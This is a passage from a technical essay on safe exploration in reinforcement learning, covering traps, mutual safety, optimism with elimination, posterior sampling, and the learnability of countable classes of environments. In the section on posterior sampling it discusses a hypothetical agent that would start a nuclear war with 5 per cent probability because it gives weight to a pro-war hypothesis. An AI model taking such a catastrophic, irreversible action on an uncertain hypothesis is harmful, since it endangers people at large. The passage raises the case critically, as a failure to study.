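Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, study systems that move continuously and at random, such as a drone in turbulent air, and assume no prior model of the dynamics. The agent starts with at least one way of controlling the system that it knows is safe. It then considers only controls that will very probably keep the system in the safe region and bring it to a place where it can be reset, and tries the one it is most uncertain about. Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove safety and accuracy guarantees, assuming that the probabilities vary smoothly with time, state and control.

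The resets make this easier than learning in a single life, but Brogat-Motte and colleagues point out that operators can often reset a chemical reactor only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur. The method also permits a small risk of failure in each trial, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent trials.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach of Turchetta and colleagues to robots that may skid. The agent knows how likely each move is to take it to each state, but not which states are safe. It adds a state to its safe set only if it can get there and back with no chance of skidding outside the states it believes to be safe. The safety value must again vary smoothly.

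In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) return to known, deterministic moves and make the computation much faster. Their algorithm estimates safety and reward from a weighted average of nearby measurements, so the time per update doesn't grow with the amount of data. It needs a starting set of safe states and a known limit on how quickly safety and reward can change. They prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and that after a finite time its policy is close to the best safe one.

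The guaranteed loss per step depends on the distance λ over which the algorithm averages. It is always more than 2Lλ, which is 0.16 with the settings used in the experiments. For the loss to tend to zero as the horizon grows, the agent would have to average over shorter distances and take more measurements.

In a test on Martian terrain, the new algorithm took 0.79 seconds to explore and never entered an unsafe state. An earlier method, SNO-MDP, took 10.73 seconds and entered an unsafe state once. Murali and colleagues also report that the new algorithm certified 1,979 states as safe, against 674 for SNO-MDP. But 1,979 can't be the number of safe cells in the grid they describe, which has only 1,600 cells (40 by 40), a sixth of them unsafe.

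### Dangers that begin abruptly

Turchetta and colleagues note that safe exploration can be impossible if the safety value is discontinuous. Suppose the value is 1 everywhere up to the edge of a cliff and −1 beyond it, with a threshold of 0. Every measurement up to the edge is the same as it would be without the cliff. If the ground beyond might also be valuable, the agent faces the same choice as on patch 2 without informative tremors, and the class is unlearnable.

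On a finite grid, every safety function has some largest difference between neighboring cells, so assuming that a limit L exists excludes nothing until L is given a value. With L = 0.08 per cell, a safety value of 1 certifies all cells up to 12 steps away as safe, even if the next cell is a cliff. The safety proof is valid but doesn't apply in that case, because the true environment isn't in the class. With L = 2, which allows for the cliff, a value of 1 certifies only the agent's current cell, so the agent can never move. An agent that has to allow for sudden changes needs another source of information, such as a sign that appears before the edge or a mentor it can ask about unfamiliar places.

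### Extrapolating from analytic dynamics

Kosoy has suggested that another assumption, analyticity, might let an agent learn about distant dangers from where it is. A function is analytic if, near every point, a convergent power series gives its values. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are examples. If we know such a function exactly on any interval, however short, we can in principle determine it everywhere. We can't do this with an arbitrary computer program, because it may contain an "if" clause that takes effect only outside the region we have studied.

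Ordinary smoothness doesn't guarantee advance signs of danger. The function that is 0 for x ≤ 0 and e^(−1/x) for x > 0 has derivatives of every order, but its values to the left of 0 give no sign that it is about to rise. If an agent knows a limit on the function's rate of change, it can extrapolate over a short distance. If the function is analytic, the agent can extrapolate over any distance, but this requires exact knowledge, which noisy real measurements can't provide.

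Suppose an agent can safely measure the danger at any x between 0 and 0.5, and must decide whether to move irreversibly to x = 1, where the reward is higher if there is no danger. Either the danger is 0 everywhere, or it is e^(k(x−1)) for some whole number k, which reaches a ruinous level of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5 the danger is e^(−k/2), which is about 0.08 for k = 5 but only 0.00005 for k = 20. If the measurements have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then to detect the danger with an error probability of 1 in 10,000, the agent needs 83 measurements when k = 5, about 12,200 when k = 10, and about 270 million when k = 20.

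This class is learnable because it is countable and, for any finite set of values of k, the agent can take enough measurements to tell whether there is a danger. However, no single horizon is long enough for every k. If the danger came from an "if" clause that took effect at x = 0.9, no number of measurements at x < 0.5 would reveal it.

Kosoy suggests this as a line of inquiry and has no theorem for it. She thinks it would be fairly easy to formalize using continuous-state Markov decision processes, but notes that finding the best policy in such a process is computationally infeasible in general. She has also considered a broader assumption, that the agent can determine the whole environment by studying the region around its starting point where it can move back and forth. Many classes satisfy this assumption, and she doesn't yet see a criterion for choosing among them.

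## Is a class learnable if each hypothesis's best policy is safe under the others?

Under the conditions so far, the agent can find out about a danger before it has to act. But some classes are learnable even though the agent never finds out. Suppose there are three slot machines, one paying 0.9 per step and the other two 0.2, and the agent can change machines whenever it likes. There is also a lever that never pays. In some environments pulling it does nothing, and in others it shuts down all three machines permanently. With three possibilities for the good machine and two for the lever, the class has six environments.

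The agent can try each machine once and then stay with the best, which keeps its regret to at most 1.4. It never learns what the lever does, but under all six hypotheses the best policy leaves the lever alone.

### Mutual safety

As before, let g_μ be the best attainable long-run average reward in environment μ from the agent's current state. For each environment ν in a finite class, let π_ν be the best long-run policy in ν, which depends only on ν's current state. The class is mutually safe if, after any history that can arise while the agent tries these policies, following π_ν for any remaining hypothesis ν doesn't lower g_μ under any remaining hypothesis μ.

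The slot machines meet this condition, but the two buttons don't, because the best policy for X presses A, which lowers the attainable reward in Y from 1 to 0.

The condition would mean little if π_ν could depend on more than ν's state. When a label names the good button, an agent certain of X would press A without reading the label, but the policy "read the label and press the button it names" loses only one step in either X or Y. If we accepted that policy as the best one for both, the pair would count as mutually safe, and so would almost any other finite learnable class.

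Unlike recoverability, mutual safety allows permanent traps, but it depends on every hypothesis in the class. Suppose we add a hypothesis under which the lever leads to a permanent reward of 1. Its best policy pulls the lever, so the class is no longer mutually safe. The class is also no longer learnable, because the only way to find out whether this hypothesis is true is to pull the lever.

### Optimism with elimination

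To prove that mutual safety is enough, suppose first that nothing in the environments is random. Each has finitely many states, so there is a constant c such that, in every environment ν, π_ν earns at least m·g_ν − c over any m steps, and no policy earns more than m·g_ν + c. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. For each remaining hypothesis ν, it works out which state its past actions would have led to if ν were true, and computes g_ν from there. It chooses the hypothesis with the highest g_ν.
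2. It follows π_ν and keeps a count of its reward since the trial began.
3. If the total after m steps is below m·g_ν − c, with g_ν as computed at the start of the trial, it discards ν and returns to step 1.

The agent never discards the true environment μ, because π_μ earns at least m·g_μ − c there. So whichever hypothesis ν the agent chooses, g_ν is at least as high as g_μ. Mutual safety ensures that g_μ keeps its initial value g, whatever trials came before. If a trial earns the reward that ν predicts, up to the constant c, the agent therefore incurs almost no regret in that trial, even if ν is false.

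A failed trial costs little as well. One step before it failed, its total was still within c of the prediction, so the trial loses at most c + 1 compared with earning g at every step. The agent discards at most N − 1 of the N hypotheses, and its last trial loses at most c. Since the best policy for the whole horizon earns at most Tg + c,

Reg_T ≤ (N − 1)(c + 1) + 2c.

This bound doesn't grow with T. For the slot machines c is 0, so the regret is at most 5 at every horizon. The agent can do better by also discarding any other hypothesis that contradicts the rewards it has seen. By the theorem on countable classes, a countable class is also learnable if every finite subset is mutually safe.

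Optimism is necessary in this procedure. Suppose one machine pays 0.5 and another pays either 0 or 1, the same on every pull. An agent that began with the hypothesis of 0 would stay with the first machine and always receive the 0.5 it expected. If the second machine actually paid 1, the agent would earn 0.5 less per pull than it could, and it would never discard its false hypothesis. An optimistic agent begins with the hypothesis of 1, so it pulls the second machine and learns from that one pull which hypothesis is true.

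The constant c is also necessary. In one earlier pair, the right button let the agent wait for a larger reward. That pair is mutually safe because neither button is a trap, but it has no such constant and is unlearnable.

### Noisy rewards

Now suppose the rewards vary independently around their means, while the agent's actions still determine how the state changes. A low total may then be bad luck, so the agent needs a tolerance. Suppose it discards ν only if the total after m steps is below

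m·g_ν − c − √(m ln T).

By Hoeffding's inequality, the true hypothesis fails this test at any given step of its trial with probability at most 1/T². Over the whole horizon the agent therefore discards it with probability at most 1/T, which adds at most 1 to the expected regret. The tolerances for up to N trials add up to at most √(NT ln T), so

Reg_T ≤ √(NT ln T) + (N − 1)(c + 1) + 2c + 1.

With ten hypotheses, the first term is about 3,400 for a horizon of 100,000 steps, or 3.4 per cent of the horizon. For a horizon of 10 million steps, it is about 40,000, or 0.4 per cent.

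The agent needs roughly (ln T)/Δ² steps to detect that it is earning Δ less reward per step than a hypothesis predicts. With a horizon of T = 100,000, that is about 1,150 steps for a shortfall of 0.1. A shortfall of 0.01 would take about 115,000 steps to detect, which is longer than the horizon, but the agent would lose at most 1,000 in total reward.

Large shortfalls can go unnoticed for a long time if the rewards come late. If a hypothesis predicts no reward for the first 50,000 steps and full reward after that, an agent with a horizon of 100,000 steps can't refute it from the rewards it receives in the first half. The constant c is then about 50,000, and the bound is useless at that horizon. For a fixed finite class, c stays the same as T grows, so the loss per step still goes to zero.

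If the state also changes at random, bad luck can lower the best attainable average. An agent that expects 1/2 because a fair coin decides which button is good may end up with 0, and this doesn't refute its hypothesis. Counting rewards, as above, is then no longer a valid test, so the agent has to judge hypotheses by the probability they assign to the whole history.

Trials come to an end when the class is finite, but algorithms such as UCRL2 have to allow for a continuum of transition probabilities, so they can't eliminate hypotheses until only one is left. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, explain that such a learner must generally keep returning to actions that look bad, to check that they are bad. Because UCRL2 and its relatives replace a policy only when a visit count has doubled, the periods they spend on bad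 actions grow longer over time. Boone and Gaujal show that, for a broad set of processes, the expected loss in the first T steps of such a period eventually grows linearly with T. Their own rule for ending a period reduces this to the order of log T when the process is ergodic, or when it is communicating and the agent knows which transitions are possible.

They assume throughout that the process is communicating. If an action were fatal, the first step would do the damage, so ending the bad period sooner wouldn't help.

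### Safety at the first step is not enough

The definition requires safety after every history that the trials can produce. The following class shows that checking each best policy only from the starting state isn't sufficient, though it would be much easier.

A machine has three arms, and in environment i only arm i gives a reward, which is 1 per step. The agent can start with any arm and switch once. A second switch breaks the machine, and no arm gives a reward after that. The agent knows all of this except which arm gives the reward.

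The best policy for environment 1 is to pull arm 1 forever. In environments 2 and 3 this earns no reward, but it does no lasting harm, because the agent can still switch to the arm that gives reward. The same is true of the other two best policies, so at the start each is safe under every other hypothesis.

Suppose the agent pulls arm 1 and gets nothing, which leaves hypotheses 2 and 3. The best policy for environment 2 is now to change to arm 2. That uses up the only harmless change, so this policy has become a trap in environment 3. Likewise, changing to arm 3 is a trap in environment 2. The agent can stay on arm 1, but it would earn nothing and learn nothing more.

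Any deterministic policy can try at most two arms before the machine breaks, so it earns nothing in at least one of the three environments. The three regrets therefore add up to at least T for any policy, random or not, and the worst-case loss is at least 1/3 per step. An agent that tries two randomly chosen arms in random order comes within 1/(3T) of this bound. With N arms and still only one harmless change, the worst-case loss is at least 1 − 2/N per step, which is 0.8 for ten arms.

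If the agent can change arms twice without harm, instead of once, the three-arm class is mutually safe. After failing on arm 1, the agent can try arm 2 and still get to arm 3, so its regret is at most 2. In general, checking mutual safety requires accounting for what the agent's earlier trials will have used up.

### Optimal from wherever the agent now stands

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) studies optimistic agents without assuming mutual safety or any other restriction on the environments. The agent discounts future rewards. From the environments consistent with its history, it picks the one where it could get the highest return from then on. It follows the best policy for that environment until an observation rules that environment out, then picks again.

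They prove that in any finite class of deterministic environments, there is a time after which this agent acts optimally. Since the class is finite, contradictions must stop at some point. From then on, the agent receives exactly what its current hypothesis predicts, and this is at least as much as any policy could earn in the true environment, which is still among the candidates. (The proof that mutual safety is sufficient uses the same comparison.)

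Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than ε below that of the best continuation. For N environments, it is at most

N · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ).

With ten environments, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 (1 per cent of the highest possible return), the bound is 4,605 steps.

In random environments, an observation may make a hypothesis improbable without contradicting it. The agent therefore discards a hypothesis when the probability it assigns to the history is less than z times the highest probability assigned by any environment in the class. With N environments, the probability that the agent's value eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best continuation's value is at least 1 − z(N − 1). For ten environments and z = 0.001, this is at least 0.991. The proof uses a theorem on merging opinions, by which, with probability 1, either the ratio of the hypothesis's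 probability for the history to the true environment's tends to zero, or the hypothesis's predictions along the agent's path converge to the true ones.

These theorems need no assumption about traps because they measure value from the current history, as Lattimore and Hutter do. In the two-button example, both hypotheses are equally promising, so the agent presses A if X comes first in its list. This press is fatal in Y, but it counts as only one bad step, and the error bound for two environments with the same γ and ε allows 921.

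In a mutually safe class, the best continuation from the agent's current position does as well in the long run as the best policy from the start. An agent that acts optimally from now on therefore also has low regret measured from the first step.

### Acting on a 5 per cent hypothesis

An agent that uses posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, draws a new hypothesis at random from time to time instead of relying on optimism as these agents do. Kosoy has used this method to argue that reinforcement learning needn't be pure trial and error, since an agent that already knows an action is bad doesn't have to try it.

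In a 2018 discussion of her research agenda, a critic agreed about actions the agent is sure of, but asked what happens when it isn't sure. Suppose the agent assigns 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is good, for example because it would eliminate other destructive technology for a long time. The agent would then start a nuclear war with 5 per cent probability in each period. If its beliefs didn't change, the chance that it had started one would exceed 1/2 after 14 periods.

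Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, or at least give it a much lower probability. The agent initially considers it more probable that war is bad, so its initial policy is to keep the peace. This policy loses value much faster under the pro-war hypothesis than under the anti-war one. She suggested that one might formalize the argument as a search for a fixed point, but she didn't give a proof.

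The reply is convincing only if the agent can observe the loss of value. Suppose each step of peace goes well with probability 0.6 if war is bad and 0.4 if war is good. Peace then gives the same evidence as the lamp. If war is bad, the agent's probability for the pro-war hypothesis will average less than 1 in 50,000 after 461 steps. But an agent using ordinary posterior sampling makes its first draw before any of these steps, so it still has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war at once. To reduce this risk, it would have to keep the peace for a while before its first draw.

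The two hypotheses may also make the same predictions about peace and differ only about what war would bring. Then the 5 per cent never changes, however long the agent keeps the peace. The policy loses value only in comparison with a war that hasn't happened, so the agent can't observe the loss. If it keeps drawing hypotheses, it will almost certainly start a war eventually.

A class that contains both hypotheses isn't mutually safe, whether the agent gives the pro-war hypothesis a probability of 5 per cent or one in a million. Mutual safety excludes the critic's example by restricting what the class may contain, so it doesn't answer the objection for an agent that takes such a hypothesis seriously. In a mutually safe class, an agent that draws a false hypothesis risks only time. With the slot machines, for example, it loses 0.7 per step until it draws again.

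Posterior sampling can also fail in a learnable class. If the agent in the lamp example considers X and Y equally likely, it samples one and immediately presses the corresponding button, because an agent certain of either hypothesis has no reason to watch the lamp. It presses the wrong button half the time. An optimistic agent makes the same mistake, since heaven is equally good under both hypotheses.

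### How the three conditions compare

A mutually safe class with no randomness always has a common safe policy, namely optimism with elimination. A class with advance signs has one too, apart from the small chance that the agent misreads a sign. A class can also have a common safe policy without mutual safety or advance signs. For example, waiting is a common safe policy when the agent can wait before pressing a button but has no lamp.

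Neither mutual safety nor advance signs implies the other. The lamp example has advance signs, but each hypothesis's best policy is a trap under the other. The slot machines are mutually safe, but the agent gets no advance sign about the lever. A learnable class can also lack both properties, as the lamp example does when we add the lever to it.

| Class | Common safe policy | Advance signs | Mutual safety | Learnable |
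|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | No | No | No | No |
| Two buttons, waiting allowed | Yes | No | No | No |
| Two buttons with a lamp, waiting allowed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three slot machines and a lever | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two buttons with a lamp and a lever, waiting allowed | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Three arms, one harmless change | Yes | No | Only at the start | No |

The table applies the advance-sign condition to every action that may be a trap. A weaker condition would require warnings only about actions that belong to the best policy for some remaining hypothesis. The agent would then need no warning about the lever, and every mutually safe class would meet this weaker condition because none of the actions it covers would be a trap.

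This suggests a rule that combines the two conditions. The agent follows the most promising hypothesis as long as the next action is safe under all the others, and looks for evidence when it isn't. With the lamp and the lever, the agent would watch the lamp before pressing a button and would never touch the lever. But the rule fails for some learnable classes. In the earlier example where the label is in the hall and the buttons are in a room with no way out, entering the room is safe under both hypotheses, so the agent would go in without reading the label.

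## Why do some countable classes have no asymptotically optimal policy?

A countable class is learnable if all its finite subsets are, but the policy in this result depends on the horizon. An agent that doesn't know how long it will run needs a single policy that does well in the long run in every environment, and some countable classes have no such policy. In the lamp example, any policy that ever pressed a button had a fixed chance of pressing the wrong one. With infinitely many environments, a single policy can fail even without noise, and even without traps.

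### A button that is dangerous at one unknown time

An agent has one button, which it can press once. Until then, it receives a reward of 0 per step. The class has one environment for each positive integer i. In environment i, pressing at step i gives a reward of 0 forever, and pressing at any other step gives a reward of 1 per step from that step on.

While the agent waits, it observes the same thing in every environment. The only thing about a policy that matters is therefore the list of probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃, … with which it presses at each step, and these add up to at most 1. In environment i, its expected long-run average reward is

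(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + …) − qᵢ.

A self-optimizing policy would need this to equal 1 for every i. The qᵢ would then have to sum to 1 while each was 0, which is impossible, so the class has no self-optimizing policy.

A single policy can come as close to optimal as we like. If the agent picks one of the first 1,000 steps at random and presses then, its long-run average reward is at least 0.999 in every environment.

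Every finite subset is learnable. If the dangerous step is one of the first n, the agent can press at step n + 1, and its regret is at most n. For the whole class, an agent with horizon T can press at step √T, rounded up. In environment i, this is the dangerous step only for horizons from (i − 1)² + 1 to i², or 9,802 to 10,000 when i = 100. At every longer horizon, the agent presses after the dangerous step, and its regret is less than √T. With a horizon of a million steps, it presses at step 1,000 and, unless that is the dangerous step, loses at most 999, or 0.1 per cent.

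At each horizon T, this rule still loses everything in one environment. For a horizon of a million, that is environment 1,000. The agent can avoid this by choosing at random among the first √T steps. Its average delay is then less than √T/2 and its chance of ruin is at most 1/√T, so its regret is less than 1.5√T in every environment. In a finite class, randomizing can reduce the worst-case loss by at most a factor equal to the number of environments. This class is infinite, so that limit doesn't apply, and randomizing reduces the worst-case loss per step from 1 to less than 1.5/√T, which approaches zero as T grows.

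### An example without traps

Ryabko and Hutter proved that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy. In a value-stable environment, an agent recovering from k bad steps loses an amount of reward that is negligible compared with k. The result can fail if the loss may be proportional to k. In Proposition 11, they construct a countable class of deterministic environments in which the agent can always recover with such a loss, and prove that the class has no self-optimizing policy.

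The agent has two actions, a and b. (The original rewards are 0, 1 and 2, which become 0, 1/2 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.) In environment ν₀, a always pays 1/2 and b always pays 0. For each s = 1, 2, 3, …, there is also an environment νₛ. Action a pays 1/2 there too, but b pays 1 at any step where two conditions hold:

- The agent has taken a at least s times.
- Its longest unbroken run of b, counting the present step, is longer than the number of times it has taken a.

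Otherwise b gives a reward of 0. The best plan in νₛ is to take action a s times and then b forever, which gives a long-run average reward of 1. In ν₀ the best long-run average is 1/2.

None of these environments contains a trap, because an agent in νₛ can always make a long enough run of b. But the run has to be longer each time the agent takes a. After 1,000 steps of a, it needs 1,001 steps of b, and the first 1,000 of those give no reward. So k bad steps can lose the agent about k in reward. On the original scale the loss is about 2k, not the k in the proposition, but the proof only needs a loss proportional to k.

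Suppose a deterministic policy p were self-optimizing for the whole class, and let it act in ν₀. If, for some s, p never took b while both conditions held, then p would receive the same rewards in νₛ as in ν₀. It would therefore act identically in both and earn at most 1/2 per step in νₛ, where 1 is attainable. So for every s, p must take b at some step where both conditions hold.

At such a step, the agent has taken a at least s times and b more often than a. Fewer than half its steps have given a reward of 1/2, and the rest have given nothing, so its average reward is below 1/4. This happens for every s, so the average reward of p in ν₀ falls below 1/4 at arbitrarily late times. Since an average of 1/2 is attainable in ν₀, p isn't self-optimizing. The argument also covers randomized policies, because a history on which the conditions for νₛ never hold has the same probability in ν₀ and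 νₛ.

Suppose an agent in ν₀ has taken action a 1,000 times and has an average reward of 0.5. To find out whether it is in one of the environments ν₁ to ν₁₀₀₀, it must take action b 1,001 times in a row, which lowers its average to about 0.25. Taking a for a long time brings the average back towards 0.5 but also makes the next test longer, so each test roughly halves the average again, however long the agent waits between tests.

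Value-stability includes a limit on the probability that recovery goes badly, and this limit must not depend on the agent's earlier actions. Ryabko and Hutter note that a small change to the same construction shows why: if the limit could depend on those actions, their theorem on countable classes would fail even if catching up involved no fixed loss of reward.

### Removing one environment

Without ν₀, the remaining environments ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, … do have a self-optimizing policy. The agent can keep a running count of how often it has taken a. Each time the count reaches a power of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), it takes b for one more step than the count, then returns to a. As soon as b gives reward 1, it takes b forever. In νₛ, this happens at the latest when the count is the first power of 2 that is at least s. From then on the agent receives reward 1 at every step, so its average reward tends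 to 1.

This policy would do badly in ν₀, because every test would fail and its average reward would be close to 1/6 by the end of each one. But if ν₀ isn't in the class, the agent knows that some test will succeed, so it can keep testing. None of the environments ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, … is value-stable, so this example illustrates Claim 13 in Ryabko and Hutter's paper, which says that a countable class of environments that aren't value-stable can still have a self-optimizing policy.

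In the example with the dangerous step, removing any one environment leaves a class that has a self-optimizing policy. If environment 7 is missing, pressing at step 7 is harmless in all the others, so a policy that presses then is self-optimizing. In Ryabko and Hutter's class, only removing ν₀ has this effect. Removing any finite number of other environments leaves infinitely many values of s, so the proof still works.

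Every finite subset of either class has a self-optimizing policy, because the agent can wait until the last dangerous step has passed or make one long enough test. So we can't tell whether a countable class has a self-optimizing policy by examining its finite subsets.

### From finite subsets to a countable class

A countable class is, however, learnable by policies tuned to the horizon exactly when each of its finite subsets is. If the class is learnable, so is each subset, because the same policies work. The converse follows from the definition by the diagonal argument already sketched, in which the agent prepares for more of the listed environments as its horizon grows.

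The argument gives an explicit rule for choosing a policy at each horizon. For each n, let π(n, T) be the policy for horizon T from a family that learns the first n environments. Let T₁ < T₂ < … be horizons such that, for every T ≥ Tₙ, π(n, T) has a loss per step below 1/n in each of those n environments. At horizon T, the agent follows π(n, T) for the largest n with Tₙ ≤ T. The rule gives no common rate of convergence, since the thresholds Tₙ may be arbitrarily far apart.

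In the dangerous button example, π(n, T) is the policy of pressing the button at step n + 1. Its regret is at most n, so its loss per step is below 1/n once T exceeds n². Under the construction, the agent therefore presses at step √T, rounded up, as in the earlier rule.

In Ryabko and Hutter's class, an agent that prepares for ν₀ to νₙ can take action a for n steps and then b for n + 1 steps. If the last b gives a reward of 1, the agent continues with b. Otherwise, it takes a from then on. It can lose reward only in the first 2n + 1 steps, so its regret in each of these environments is at most 2n + 1. For a horizon of a million steps, the construction gives n = 706 and a regret of at most 1,413. Both classes are therefore learnable, although neither has a self-optimizing policy.

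A common way to turn policies for fixed horizons into a single policy is to run the one for 1,000 steps, then start over with the one for 2,000, and so on. This works in a bandit, where the past has no lasting effect. With the dangerous button, the agent has already pressed it by the end of the first 1,000 steps and can't start over. In ν₀ the agent can always test again, but each time it has taken action a since the start makes the test longer.

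### Uncountable classes

The diagonal argument requires a list of all the environments, so it doesn't apply to uncountable classes. Ryabko and Hutter's Claim 12 is that some uncountable classes of value-stable environments have no self-optimizing policy. In their example, the agent guesses the next bit of an infinite sequence of zeros and ones and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Each possible sequence defines one environment, and all of these environments are value-stable because a wrong guess has no effect on later bits. But for every deterministic policy, there is a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong.

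No family of policies can learn all sequences, even with a different policy for each horizon, although every finite subset is learnable. If only N sequences are possible, an agent that always guesses the next bit given by most of the remaining sequences makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 10 for 1,024 sequences. But for any family of policies, we can build a sequence that it fails to learn. We choose the bits from step 11 to step 100 so that the policy for horizon 100 guesses each correctly with probability at most 1/2. We then choose the bits from step 101 to step 1,000 in the same way against the policy for horizon 1,000, and so on for each power of 10. The expected regret on this sequence is at least 0.45T at each horizon T = 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on.

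Some uncountable classes can still be learned. For example, UCRL2 learns the uncountable class of communicating Markov decision processes with a given number of states and actions. Processes with nearly equal probabilities have nearly the same good policies, so the agent only has to identify the true process approximately. Approximation doesn't help in the same way with sequences, because two sequences may agree for a million bits and then differ at every step. Ryabko and Hutter leave open what condition could replace countability in their theorem.

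### Doing well from the current position

Lattimore and Hutter's asymptotic optimality depends only on value from the agent's current position onward, so it is easy to satisfy with the dangerous button. A policy that presses the button at step 1 is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment because all continuations after the press are equally good.

Other countable classes have no asymptotically optimal policy even by this standard. Lattimore and Hutter consider all computable deterministic environments, which form a countable class because there are only countably many computer programs. Their Theorem 8 has three parts:

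1. If the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for this class.
2. No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal for it.
3. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), no policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal for it.

They define a policy as a rule that gives one action for each history. Leike emphasizes that the negative results on strong optimality and on long horizons hold only for such deterministic policies.

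The proof of the first part uses an environment μ with two actions, up and down, where up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives a reward of 0. For any step t, a block is the shortest run of steps starting at t that carries more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.99, every block is 29 steps long.

Suppose a policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal. If it took the action *down* throughout infinitely many blocks in μ, then at the start of each one its value would be below 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. That is more than 1/8 below the optimum, so the gap would not tend to zero. So there is a step k after which π never takes *down* for a whole block.

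Now let μₖ be an environment that behaves like μ until the last step of the first block, starting at step k or later, in which the agent takes only down. From that step on, down pays 1. The policy π never completes such a block, so it takes the same actions and gets the same rewards in μₖ as in μ, and its value is at most 1/2. An agent that took down forever from any step at or after k would get nothing during steps that carry at most a quarter of the weight and 1 per step after that, so its value would be at least 3/4. The policy therefore falls short of the optimal value in μₖ by at least 1/4 at every step from k on. Since the discount function is computable, μₖ is too, so it belongs to the class and π isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

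Neither μ nor any μₖ contains traps. With γ = 0.99, the agent can test at any time whether down has begun to give the better reward. The test takes at most 29 steps, and a failed one loses only 14.5 units of reward. But the better reward may become available after any number of failed tests. If the agent stops testing, it may miss that reward, and if it tests forever, its value falls by more than 1/8 again and again.

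An agent can easily achieve optimal long-run average reward in this class by choosing down for 29 steps starting at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on, and staying with down once it gives a reward of 1. In μ, this policy runs 15 tests in the first million steps and has a regret of about 218. It is self-optimizing for μ and all the μₖ, but its value at the start of each test is too low for strong asymptotic optimality.

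In Ryabko and Hutter's class, by contrast, always taking a is strongly asymptotically optimal in every νₛ if γ is 0.99. After 1,000 steps of a, the reward of 1 is at least 1,000 steps away, and all rewards from that point on together carry only about 0.00004 of the remaining discount weight. By taking a, the agent has moved the better reward so far away that, with such a short horizon, missing it makes almost no difference to the policy's value.

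| Class | Learnable | Self-optimizing policy | Deterministic strongly asymptotically optimal policy (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button with one dangerous step | Yes | No | Yes |
| ν₀, ν₁, ν₂, … | Yes | No | Yes |
| μ, μ₁, μ₂, … | Yes | Yes | No |

The second part of Theorem 8 has a short proof. For any computable policy, consider the environment that gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes the action the policy would take, and 1 otherwise. This environment is computable because the policy is. The policy always receives 0 there, while the best continuation receives 1 per step from any point, so the environment has no traps.

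### How far ahead the agent looks

Weak asymptotic optimality allows the agent to keep testing, as long as the gap between its policy's value and the optimal value tends to zero on average over time. Whether this is possible depends on how long the tests must be, which in turn depends on the discount function.

With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)) in the third part of the theorem, the total weight remaining at step t is 1/t, and half of it falls on the next t steps. For an agent at step 1,000, the next 1,000 steps therefore count as much as everything after them, and at step one million, the next million steps do. A reward that takes that long to unlock still matters, so the agent has to run tests that last as many steps as it has already taken.

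Lattimore and Hutter's proof again uses the actions up and down, but now down pays 1/4 until the agent has taken it at every step from some t to 2t. If a policy makes infinitely many such tests in the environment where down never improves, its average gap at the end of each test is at least 1/64. If it stops testing, it stays at least 1/8 below the optimum in some environment. As in ν₀, each test must take up a fixed share of the agent's life so far, though here this is because of the discount function rather than the rules of the environment.

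The weights e^(−√t)/√t lie between these and geometric discounting. At step 10,000, half of the remaining weight falls on the next 139 steps, and at step one million, half falls on the next 1,387. The horizon keeps growing, but a test takes up a shrinking share of the agent's life.

Leike cites two 2013 results by Tor Lattimore that make the boundary more exact. If the effective horizon doesn't become negligible compared with t, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments. If the horizon never shrinks but becomes negligible compared with t, an agent called BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, even when the environments are random. BayesExp explores for a whole effective horizon whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a threshold that falls over time.

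For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter had already constructed a weakly asymptotically optimal policy for all computable deterministic environments. The agent has a list of the environments and usually follows the best policy for the first one that is consistent with its history. At each step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. On average, it takes only about 95 of its first million steps in such bursts.

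The first consistent environment on the list changes only finitely often, because the agent never moves past the true one. Suppose the agent settles on a false environment whose best policy does noticeably worse than the optimum for a fixed share of the time. Then, with probability 1, infinitely many bursts begin when the agent is doing worse. Under geometric discounting, some fixed number of steps h is enough to reveal the difference, and the bursts eventually become longer than h. With two actions, random choices match the true environment's best policy for h steps with probability 2^(−h). Because this probability stays the same, with probability 1 some burst will match that policy, produce an observation that contradicts the false environment, and rule it out. The environment on which the agent settles must therefore have a best policy that does almost as well as possible on average.

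The proof guarantees success only in the limit. Suppose the agent's list begins with μ, the true environment is μ₁, and γ is 0.99. The agent then keeps choosing "up" until a burst happens to contain 29 consecutive choices of "down". Getting 29 heads in a row takes about a billion coin flips on average. Since the agent makes so few random choices, it would make its billionth only at a step whose number has about 20,000 digits.

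The policy isn't computable, as we would expect from the second part of Theorem 8. It makes random choices, and it also has to find the first environment consistent with the history, which no program can do in general. Lattimore and Hutter think a suitable fixed sequence can replace the random choices, making the policy deterministic.

### Exploring forever with vanishing probability

A randomized policy can avoid the result in the first part of Theorem 8. It can explore infinitely often while its probability of exploring tends to zero, so that its value approaches the optimum. If single steps of exploration were enough, exploring with probability 1/t at step t would work, because the sum of 1/t is infinite.

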